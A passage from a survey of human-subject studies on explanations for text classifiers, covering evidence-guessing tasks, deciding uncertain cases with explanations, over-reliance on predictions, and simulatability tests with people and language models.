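| LIME, 500 samples | 82 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 90 | 80 | 79 | 67 |
| Deleting one word | 92 | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| Gradient | 91 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

Wrong predictions are more informative, because when a prediction is right, workers can guess it by reading the text and naming its class. On posts that the network had correctly assigned to the positive class, workers guessed right 65% of the time with highlights from the one-word deletion method and 66% with random highlights. Testing only such cases would have made the method look useless, although it clearly beat random words on wrong predictions.

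In another experiment with the gradient method, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. On correctly classified positive reviews, accuracy fell from 94% with no replacements to 82% with four and 74% with eight. The task can therefore detect gradual damage to an explanation, at least when the damage is random.

### How the guesses relate to automatic scores

Nguyen also computed two automatic scores for every explanation. The switching point is the measure from Zafar and colleagues' deletion test, the share of words deleted before the predicted class changes. The other score averages the fall in the predicted class's probability as the ten highest-ranked words are deleted one after another:

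$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus 1..k})\right],\qquad K=10$$

Here $f(x_{\setminus 1..k})$ is the probability without the top k words. On reviews, the switching point was 68% for random words, 20% for LIME with 500 samples, and 6% to 7% for LIME with 5,000 samples, single-word deletion, and the gradient. The methods that did best on this measure also helped people most.

The relation was much weaker for individual explanations. Nguyen correlated the scores with the share of workers who guessed correctly, separately for each class and for correct and incorrect predictions. On reviews, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.37 for the fall in probability and between −0.08 and −0.28 for the switching point. Nguyen calls them moderate. Only five workers judged each explanation, so the share of correct guesses is imprecise, which lowers any correlation. The classifier's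 confidence also mattered. In a regression that controlled for confidence and the type of prediction, the share of correct guesses was about 4 points lower when the switching point was 10 percentage points higher. The regression explained 18% of the variation in that share.

For correctly classified posts in the positive class, both correlations had the wrong sign, meaning that explanations with better automatic scores misled people slightly more often. This was probably because the network had learned accidental patterns in the newsgroups. One post came from the atheism group, but the network confidently assigned it to Christianity. The highlights included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary", all more common in the Christianity group. Deleting a few of them changed the network's prediction, yet workers guessed "atheism". In a film review, the network treated "quentin" and "clint"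 as signs of praise because of the films in its training data, and most workers guessed wrongly too.

In both cases, the explanation scored lower because it showed words that the network had probably used but that people did not associate with the predicted class. Nguyen suggests also showing how often each word occurs in each class, so that readers can see why "clint" counts as positive.

### The same task with BERT

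Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, repeated the guessing task with BERT. They took 100 film reviews and 100 news articles in four categories, all correctly classified, and showed workers the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-ranked words. The words stayed in their original order, with dots in place of the hidden ones. Five workers answered each question, and it counted as correct only if the right class got more votes than any other answer, including "I don't know". This strict rule explains how random words could score below 50% on reviews with only two classes. The table gives the percentage of texts recognised:

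| Method | Reviews, 5 words | Reviews, 40 words | News, 5 words | News, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 87 | 79 | 80 |
| Gradient | 75 | 85 | 65 | 77 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 84 | 73 | 80 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 67 | 61 | 77 |
| LIME | 30 | 44 | 33 | 75 |
| Random words | 25 | 54 | 46 | 73 |

Random words again revealed the topic of a text more easily than its sentiment. With 40 words, the methods hardly differed on the news articles. Almost any selection of that size revealed the topic, so a test with few words is more informative.

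Showing workers more words did not always help them guess the class. For 28 of the 100 reviews, they recognised it from a shorter list of words selected by integrated gradients but not from a longer one. Lu and colleagues attribute this to single words that change the impression of the whole text. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because different workers judged the lists of different lengths.

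LIME, the best method in the 2019 study, did no better than random words overall. Lu and colleagues suspect that methods do worse when they compute attributions on embeddings instead of whole words, but integrated gradients also work on embeddings and had the best overall score. LIME's settings may be a better explanation. Lu and colleagues used a software library's defaults, whereas Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 samples per text, and in Nguyen's automatic tests LIME improved steadily as the number of samples increased. Lu and colleagues also cite earlier results for BERT on film reviews in which LIME had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the methods compared. Their experiment is weak evidence about LIME in general until someone repeats it with a carefully configured LIME.

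They then repeated the experiment with misclassified texts, but counted the true class as the right answer. Five words selected by integrated gradients revealed the true category of 50% of the news articles, compared with 15% for five random words. In the 2019 task, this would have lowered the method's score.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) applied Nguyen's task to an LSTM, a CNN and the transformer BERT, with nine annotators and 100 film reviews. It limited each selected feature to five words because two of its methods could otherwise return very long phrases. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) tested explanations of DistilBERT, also a transformer. It had people label texts with words highlighted by LIME, SHAP or attention, or at random, and measured their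 response times as well as their accuracy.

### Why LIME did well

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni say LIME succeeds because it checks that the predicted class becomes much less probable without the evidence words. If the classifier is accurate, these words should be related in meaning to the class. The decision trees also favour n-grams related to the predicted class, but they imitate the network as a whole, so their evidence may be less relevant to a particular text.

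Nguyen's results partly support this account. Deleting one word at a time also measures the effect on the predicted class's probability, and it helped people about as much as LIME did. But the signed gradient did equally well without deleting anything. All three methods track whether a word raises or lowers the output for the predicted class, and this may matter more than deletion.

The account also holds only if the classifier has learned words that people associate with the class. "Clint" passes LIME's check if removing it makes "positive" less probable, but readers can't guess the class from it. LIME's high score therefore reflects the words the two networks learned to use as well as the quality of the method.

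### Typical words the classifier did not use

If faithful explanations can lose points in this task, unfaithful ones can win them. A program could take the predicted class c and select the three words in the text that are most typical of it in the training data:

$$\text{score}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w\mid \text{other classes})}$$

An explanation method might do well on this task using only the classifier's prediction and the text. For a positive prediction, it would pick words such as "great" and "excellent" if the review contained them. It might even do well on misclassified texts, since most negative reviews include some praise.

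Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer together with a simulator, a simple model that predicted the classifier's output from the words the explainer selected. Two people then guessed the classifier's predictions for 200 film reviews from the selected words, shown in random order. They were right 96.75% of the time with the trained explainer's words and 89.25% with those of the best other method, even though the trained explainer selected 2.7 words on average and the other methods selected five or more.

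The trained explainer achieved this with a small vocabulary. Treviso and Martins measured the variety of the selected words by their entropy, which was 6.05 for the explainer and 9.38 for attention. If these figures are in bits, they correspond to about 66 and 670 equally frequent words. By the end of training, this explainer had access to the predicted class for only 20% of the training examples. When it always had access, the entropy fell to 3.72, or about 13 words, and the simulator guessed 99.9% of the predictions correctly.

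A handful of stock words can hardly describe what determined each individual prediction, yet they got the highest score on the guessing task. The classifier may still have used the selected words, since words like "excellent" probably matter to any sentiment classifier. The training also included a term that encouraged the explainer to reproduce the classifier's internal state.

A high score from a machine simulator doesn't guarantee that people will understand the words, either. On SNLI's sentence pairs, the simulator correctly guessed 93.5% of the predictions from the trained explainer's words, while people guessed only 58%. The explainer and the simulator had apparently learned a code that people could not read.

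Even faithful evidence can give a false impression if it is one-sided. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that attributions computed for a particular class can hide features that support other classes, making that class look more likely than it is. Methods score higher on the second task when their evidence is one-sided in this way. A high score shows that people can recognise the predicted class from the evidence. To show that the evidence also reflects how the classifier works, a method would at least have to score higher than the program that selects typical words. The 2019 study did not include that program.

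### Which sentences support the class best

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked workers to compare explanations instead of guessing the predicted class. Workers saw the predicted class and two copies of a film review, each with three highlighted sentences. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the class, or called them equal. At least two reliable workers had to agree.

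The sentences came from two convolutional networks. One learned by itself how much attention to give each sentence, while the other also learned from sentences that people had marked as reasons for the class. Strout and colleagues used the 166 of 200 test reviews that both networks classified correctly. Workers preferred the sentences from the network trained on human markings for 43% of these reviews, preferred those from the other network for 20%, and considered them equal for 36%.

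A second comparison tested the attention network against three random sentences. Workers preferred the attention network's sentences for 57% of the reviews and the random ones for 16%, with 27% equal. Random sentences are a fairly strong control here. The reviews averaged 32 sentences, and people had marked about eight in each training review. Three random sentences from such a review include at least one marked sentence with a probability of

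$$1-\frac{24}{32}\cdot\frac{23}{31}\cdot\frac{22}{30}\approx 0.59$$

This control shows that the attention network selected relevant sentences better than chance, but not that its predictions depended on them. Workers already knew the class and judged only how well the sentences supported it, so the experiment measures plausibility. Training on human markings directly encourages a network to select sentences that people find convincing.

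Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks had misclassified. The network trained on human markings tended to select sentences supporting the wrong class, while the attention network selected more sentences supporting the true class. There were too few such reviews to draw a conclusion. Sentences that support the wrong class would score better on the guessing task, but sentences that cast doubt on the prediction would be more useful to someone who has to check it.

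## Deciding uncertain cases with the help of explanations

When a classifier's prediction is uncertain, a person can decide instead. In their third task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether explanations help people decide such cases. They chose texts for which the better network gave its predicted class a probability below 70%. Participants saw the predicted class, the probability of every class, and up to three fragments each of evidence and counter-evidence, but not the text itself. They had to name the text's true class, so they lost points for repeating the network's mistakes, whereas in the guessing task they had gained points for doing so. They could not answer "no preference", because they could always rely on the probabilities.

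### What following the classifier earns

As in the other tasks, the network had misclassified half of the 100 texts. A participant who confidently chose the predicted class every time would gain 1 point on 50 texts and lose 1 point on the other 50:

$$\frac{50\cdot 1+50\cdot(-1)}{100}=0$$

Following the network without confidence would halve the gains and losses, and the average would still be 0. These are the scores of the real participants:

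| Method | Reviews, all | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Abstracts, all | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.43 | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Random n-grams | −0.01 | 0.54 | −0.55 | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.02 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| LRP, words | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| LRP, n-grams | 0.08 | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
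| DeepLIFT, words | −0.03 | 0.47 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.05 | 0.51 | −0.42 | 0.06 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| Decision trees | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.29 | −0.50 |

Random words scored 0.53 on correctly classified reviews and −0.43 on misclassified ones. The first score is high mostly because participants followed the network's prediction. Half the difference between the two scores is 0.48, which measures how strongly participants leaned towards the predicted class. If they were always confident, they chose that class about 74% of the time. The average of the two scores is 0.05, which measures how strongly they leaned towards the true class.

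The crowd workers agreed with one another more than in the other two tasks, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.5. This is weak evidence that the fragments were informative, because workers would also agree if they all followed the same prediction.

On reviews, the decision trees had the highest overall score, 0.10, and neither random baseline was significantly worse. On abstracts, LRP's n-grams scored 0.17, compared with 0.01 for random words and 0.02 for random n-grams. If individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.8, this gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

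Every method scored below zero on misclassified texts. LRP's n-grams scored −0.26 on misclassified abstracts, about the same as random n-grams. Their advantage over random n-grams came entirely from correctly classified abstracts, where they scored 0.60 and random n-grams scored 0.29. LRP's n-grams seem to have helped people recognise when the network was right, but not to correct its mistakes.

A control group that saw only the probabilities, which the study lacked, could have scored above zero. Suppose a participant follows every prediction but claims to be confident only about the 50 with the highest probabilities. If the network is right about 60% of these and 40% of the others, the participant scores

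$$0.5\cdot(0.6-0.4)+0.5\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(0.4-0.6)=0.05$$

This equals the score of random words on reviews and is half that of the best method.

The even split between right and wrong predictions also makes following the network look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a two-class classifier is right as often as its probabilities imply, and its uncertain predictions have an average probability of 60%. Always following it confidently would then score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Weighting the decision trees' scores on reviews the same way gives 0.6 × 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.2. Under these assumptions, people with the best explanations would have done no better than if they had confidently accepted every prediction.

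### Evidence that fails to convince

Some explanations helped participants overrule the network. For one computer science abstract, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48, mathematics 0.45 and computer science only 0.07. LRP's evidence for physics was "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". Bandit problems and policy gradients belong to machine learning, and the participant confidently chose computer science. Someone who distrusted the prediction but had only the probabilities would have chosen mathematics.

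Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use this case to explain why LRP did better here than in the guessing task. LRP's evidence is usually convincing only for right predictions, so readers can tell these from wrong ones. Listing a fragment on the wrong side also does little harm, because readers can recognise which class "policy gradients" suggests. This requires some knowledge of the subject, which the students who judged the abstracts had. A method whose evidence was always unconvincing would not help, because people would overrule correct predictions too.

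LIME was the best method in the guessing task but scored only 0.02 on reviews and −0.02 on abstracts in this one. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, it finds good evidence both for and against the predicted class, which leaves people undecided, and the single words it highlights lack context. If so, LIME may have described the network accurately, because a text that gets nearly equal probabilities for two classes may well contain good evidence for each. But participants already knew from the probabilities that the two classes were close.

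In another abstract, a fragment's usefulness depended on where it ended. The abstract introduces "mnesor theory" as an adaptation of vectors to artificial intelligence. The network gave mathematics the highest probability (0.552) and again gave the true class, computer science, the lowest (0.108). LRP's counter-evidence included "to artificial intelligence", an obvious clue. The decision trees' only counter-evidence was "vectors to artificial", which stops just before "intelligence", the most useful word. The trees had the lowest overall score on abstracts but the highest on reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that the trees' few, often repetitive fragments were not enough to choose among three similar subjects.

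### Better decisions or more agreement

In practice, people who decide uncertain cases can usually read the text. An explanation may then improve their decisions, or it may just make them more willing to accept the classifier's prediction. Suppose a two-class classifier is right in a proportion c of cases, and people accept a proportion $a_r$ of its right predictions and $a_w$ of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is

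$$c\,a_r+(1-c)(1-a_w)$$

If c is high, people can become more accurate by accepting more predictions, whether right or wrong. If c is one half, they beat chance only if they accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. To detect over-reliance, which means accepting wrong predictions too readily, a study has to report $a_w$ or an equivalent measure.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Travellers had written the genuine reviews, and paid workers had invented the others. A linear classifier was right about 87% of the test reviews. Each group of 80 workers received a different kind of help:

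| Help | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Predicted class | 61.9 |
| Predicted class and two similar training reviews | 69.7 |
| Predicted class and heatmap | 72.5 |
| Predicted class and the classifier's accuracy | 74.6 |

The heatmap coloured the ten words with the largest weights, without showing which class they supported. It raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over the predicted class alone, but this is not enough to show that people used it to judge individual predictions. Workers with the heatmap accepted 78.7% of all predictions. Had they accepted right and wrong ones equally often, their accuracy would have been

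$$0.87\cdot 0.787+0.13\cdot 0.213\approx 0.712$$

The actual figure was 72.5%, so their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones added only about one percentage point.

Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that coloured random words. Workers who saw it accepted 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than workers who saw only the predicted class. Workers who saw the real heatmap accepted even more, so the choice of coloured words had some effect, but much of the increase did not depend on it.

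People also accepted more predictions when told that the classifier was right 50% of the time than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though such a classifier would be useless for this task. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced agreement by about 10 percentage points. If people misread a percentage, they may well misread a heatmap too.

### A model worse than its users

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) chose Wikipedia comments that their model often misjudged, so that people couldn't gain accuracy just by agreeing with it. Participants predicted what share of other people would call a comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges from under 25% to over 75%. The right answers came from 54 people's ratings of each comment. By this standard, the model was right 37.5% of the time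 and participants without help were right 54.4% of the time.

Each of the six conditions had 80 participants, who each judged 48 comments. Full highlights marked everything the model classified as toxic, partial ones marked only the most indicative passage, and keywords came from a much simpler model that did not use context. The first four columns are percentages of all answers.

| Help | Right | Same as model | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
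|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 43.2 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4 | 43.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5 | 53.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 11.6 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8 | 53.1 | 34.6 | 13.5 | 9.88 |

Seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it by about 10 percentage points but did not improve their accuracy. The agreement figures need to be compared with the control group, because people who never saw a prediction still gave the same answer as the model 43.2% of the time. When the prediction was visible, adding highlights did not significantly change accuracy or agreement. The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on accuracy, but could easily have missed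 a smaller one.

Highlights changed which mistakes people made. When shown without the model's prediction, they led people to underestimate toxicity more often and overestimate it less often. Comments that the model classified as harmless had no highlights, so people probably paid less attention to toxic passages that the model had missed. A moderation service that mainly aims to catch abuse could therefore do worse with highlights, even if overall accuracy hardly changed.

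The highlights also had one clear benefit in that they removed the extra time people needed when they saw a prediction. Simple keywords seemed to work as well as the model's own highlights, so there is no sign that this benefit depended on explaining the model faithfully. The experiment did not include random highlights.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

When a model is about as accurate as its users, each can correct the other's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that earlier studies had mostly tested a less useful kind of improvement. In the studies they reviewed, including Lai and Tan's, explanations brought people's accuracy closer to that of a more accurate model, but the model would have done better alone.

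They therefore chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which a transformer was right 84% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone. About 100 participants per condition judged whether the reviews were positive or negative. The control group saw the predicted class and the model's confidence. Other groups also saw words that LIME had selected, either for the predicted class alone or for both classes.

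People working alone classified 82% of the beer reviews correctly. When they were shown the model's prediction and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either people or the model alone. Adding LIME's evidence for the predicted class gave 88%, which was not significantly different. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score for book reviews either, or for reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

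On beer reviews and LSAT questions, evidence for the predicted class made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out on beer reviews, so the overall difference there was small. But on book reviews, such evidence improved decisions about wrong predictions by about 5%, possibly because most people could recognise the model's mistakes there without help.

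Showing people evidence for both classes, much as in the 2019 task, seemed to make them less inclined to accept wrong predictions, but also right ones. Bansal and colleagues tried to keep the benefit and limit the drawback by explaining both classes only when the model's confidence was below its median. People relied less on the model in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. To correct a mistake, they had to distrust the prediction and also work out the right answer.

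In this experiment, the model's confidence alone was a difficult baseline for explanations to improve on. In each set of reviews, seven of the model's eight mistakes were among its 25 least confident predictions, so someone who checked only those could find almost every mistake without an explanation. An explanation would have been most useful for the remaining mistake in each set, which the model made with high confidence.

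### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a classification in sentences. *BiasX* (2023) tested whether such explanations help moderators recognise subtly toxic posts. The explanations spelled out the social bias that a post implied. Some of the more than 450 participants saw explanations written by people, and others saw explanations from GPT-3.5, an early language model. Control groups saw no explanation or only the name of the targeted group. *BiasX* found that the explanations helped people detect the harder cases. A written explanation can tell a reader about an unfamiliar stereotype, which highlighting cannot do. It can therefore improve a person's decision without describing how a classifier made its own.

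Written explanations can also persuade people without improving their decisions. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people classify news articles as left, center or right, first alone and then with a label and explanation from GPT-4. People became more confident whether or not the label matched the publisher's political rating. The odds that they changed their answer were about three times as high with a three-point explanation as with a one-sentence one, which would, for example, raise a 10% chance of switching to 25%.

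The experiment had no group that saw only the label, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label. GPT-4 also gave different labels in the two conditions for 8 of the 60 articles. It is hard to say whether switching improved the answers because the publisher's rating is only a convention. Two trained annotators agreed with it on 90% and 82% of the articles. The experiment took place in August 2024, and explanations from newer models may have different effects.

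Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured agreement with a model's right answers separately from recovery from its wrong ones, which means rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one. These measures apply directly to text classification, although the study used other tasks. In one experiment, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model got about 60% of them right.

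| Help | Agreement with right answers (%) | Recovery from wrong answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

People who saw the model's explanations agreed with it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong (recovery), so their gain in accuracy was not just greater compliance. Only this group scored above the 60% they would have reached by accepting every answer. Even so, people left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. The groups were small, and the paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

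The result did not extend to visual puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities instead recovered from 37.5%, although the differences between the groups were not significant. In a separate experiment with such puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The contrast may arise because readers can check a written argument more easily against an LSAT question than against a pattern of shapes.

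All these experiments assume that someone has already decided which cases people should see. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a moderation system that makes this choice by comparing the answers of three language models. The models classified 171 posts from a Korean dataset of offensive language, and the system passed the 28 posts on which they disagreed to three graduate students from other countries. The students' majority decision was right for 21 of these posts (75%), compared with 12 (43%) for GPT-4o, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of any explanation. The models agreed on the other 143 posts but were wrong about 31 of them. The students' majority decision was wrong for only seven posts, so more than four-fifths of the system's errors were in posts that no person had checked.

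## Predicting the classifier's answers on new texts

A person who understands how a classifier works should be able to predict its answers on new texts. Simulatability is how well someone who has seen the explanations can do this. The guessing task in the 2019 study did not test simulatability, because the fragments came from the same text participants were guessing about. They did not have to learn anything that would hold for other texts.

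A stricter test has these steps:

1. The simulator, a person or a language model, studies some texts together with the classifier's predictions.
2. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. This is the no-explanation control.
3. The same simulator, or another one, studies the same texts and predictions with explanations added.
4. It predicts the outputs for the new texts, without explanations of those texts.
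5. The researcher subtracts the accuracy in step 2 from the accuracy in step 4.

Let f be the classifier, and let $g_0$ and $g_E$ be the simulator's answers without and with explanations. On n new texts the gain is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[g_E(x_i)=f(x_i)\right]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[g_0(x_i)=f(x_i)\right]$$

Step 4 leaves out the explanations because they can reveal the classifier's answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) object that Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, which includes the explanations, is trivial for many methods. LIME, for example, provides a predicted probability that all but reveals the output.

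Participants can also score well by ignoring the classifier and judging the text themselves. Hase and Bansal's text classifier was right about 81% of film-review sentences, so a perfect judge of sentiment would match it 81% of the time on an ordinary sample. They therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for each class, which lowers this strategy's score to 50%. They also required an answer for every text, because letting people skip texts favors methods that explain a few cases precisely and are useless for the rest.

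### Two tests with students

Hase and Bansal ran two kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the classifier's outputs for 16 or 32 new ones, studied the original 16 again with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw a text, its true class and the classifier's prediction, and predicted the output for an edited version. They then predicted it again with an explanation of the original text. The edited version had a 50% chance of receiving the same prediction, so students could not infer the answer from the original prediction.

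The study covered five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words with their weights. Anchor, a later method by LIME's inventors, listed words whose presence makes the same prediction very likely. The prototype method replaced the classifier with a network that compares the text with stored training examples, and showed the most similar one. The decision-boundary method edited the text word by word until the prediction changed. A fifth group of participants saw all four combined.

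Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the classifier's outputs for film reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy afterwards, in percentage points pooled over the two tests, and the students' average rating of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Method | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.86 |
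| Prototype | 3.7 | ±9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | ±13.3 | 3.85 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | ±11.1 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are so wide that a method could have raised accuracy by 10 points without the study detecting it. Two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons did show significant gains. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on a table of personal data used to predict income, and the prototype method raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test with reviews and personal data pooled. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons at the 0.05 level.

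They attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. But the students also saw the same examples and test items a second time, and no comparison group did so without explanations. Seeing them again would tend to exaggerate the gains, so it does not explain why the gains were so small.

A pair of sentences from the counterfactual test suggests why word weights are often of little use for new texts. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative. LIME had given each of its five words a weight below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91, so its explanation gave no sign that these edits would matter. Anchor's rule contained only "bittersweet" and no longer applied once that word was gone.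 Attributions cover only the words in the original text, so a reader has to guess how the classifier treats "teary" or "devoid". After participants saw explanations, 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

A researcher could not have told from the students' ratings alone which explanations helped them predict the classifier's answers. Students rated whether each explanation showed them why the system had reached its prediction, and were told to ignore whether the prediction was correct. On film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating but produced one of the smallest gains. For individual explanations in the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so a modest relation is still possible.

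Some students also said that when making their predictions, they had trouble remembering what they had learned. So if an explanation method fails the forward test, its explanations may have been uninformative, or people may have forgotten them.

### Editing a text to change the prediction

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 2021) tried to make learning easier. Their 173 crowd workers worked with classifiers that distinguish genuine from fake hotel reviews, the same task as in Lai and Tan's experiment. People are right about 60% of the time on this task, while the two classifiers, a linear model and BERT, were right 87.8% and 89.8% of the time. Judging the reviews themselves could therefore help participants little, and they had few preconceptions about which words should matter.

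Each participant saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each review, they first guessed the classifier's prediction. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence and, if possible, change its prediction, without altering the experience the review described. For instance, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not add an unfriendly waiter. The screen showed the new prediction and confidence after each edit. It also highlighted words according to the explanation method, but only on training reviews. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

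The first column of figures covers all 30 guesses. The others refer to the test reviews.

| Classifier and explanation | Guesses right (%) | Fall in confidence (points) | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 53.1 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Linear model, its own weights | 54.5 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
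| BERT, weights of a linear copy | 60.5 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| BERT, the same weights and cue words | 55.7 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. The linear model adds up one weighted number per word, and the highlights showed those weights, so its explanation was completely faithful. People still guessed right only 54.5% of the time, presumably because they could not add up the effects of a hundred words in their heads. Low simulatability is therefore no evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. The 54.5% also includes guesses on the first reviews, before anyone had seen an explanation, which makes a later improvement harder to detect.

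Some explanations did help people with editing, which only requires knowing a few words that push the prediction one way or the other. Arora and colleagues trained a simple model, the "linear copy", to reproduce BERT's predictions on 13,700 further hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw the linear copy's weights as highlights, plus a list of the 20 words that most strongly indicated each class. On test reviews, without the highlights or the list, this group reduced BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the control group did (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). LIME and integrated gradients gave no significant benefit on test reviews.

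The evidence for the other two apparent gains is weaker. Arora and colleagues describe the linear model's 3-point advantage over its control as significant at the 0.05 level, but in their regression results they report an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 and mark it as significant only at the 0.1 level. The same is true of the 5-point advantage for the linear copy's weights without the cue words.

The success of the cue words suggests that global explanations are better for predicting a classifier's answers on new texts. Participants can apply a list that covers the whole classifier to the next review, while LIME's weights describe a review they have already read. But the experiment did not compare BERT's list with one from another source. A linear model trained only on the true labels might have produced many of the same words, since both classifiers learned from the same data. If that list worked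 as well, it would mean participants had learned about fake hotel reviews in general rather than about BERT in particular.

In the editing task, participants made more than 40% of their edits to the top fifth of highlighted words, so they were evidently following the highlights. Inattention is therefore unlikely to be the main reason LIME didn't help. Editing these words reduced the classifier's confidence less with LIME than with integrated gradients or the linear copy.

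### Language models in place of participants

Arora and colleagues spent about 4,000 dollars to compare seven conditions. Even that is cheap compared with what small effects require. Hase and Bansal's interval for LIME on film reviews was ±9.6 points with 190 responses. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval of ±2 points would take roughly

$$190\times\left(\frac{9.6}{2}\right)^2\approx 4{,}400$$

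responses for each method. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models as simulators. Sun and colleagues had to train a separate simulator for each kind of explanation, whereas a large language model can learn from examples in its prompt.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used this approach to compare concept explanations. Their methods find concepts automatically, so nobody has to collect examples of each one as in TCAV. The best-performing method, non-negative matrix factorisation, starts from a table A with one row of internal activations per text and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

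$$A\approx UW$$

Each row of W is a concept, and U contains the strength of each concept in each text. The most successful variant describes a concept to the simulator by listing the five words that activate it most. The gradient multiplied by the concept's activation measures how much the concept contributed to a prediction.

The prompt describes the task and lists the classes. Depending on the condition, it also explains which concepts matter for each class and gives 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions and the concepts behind them. The simulator then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong about half of the 40 texts.

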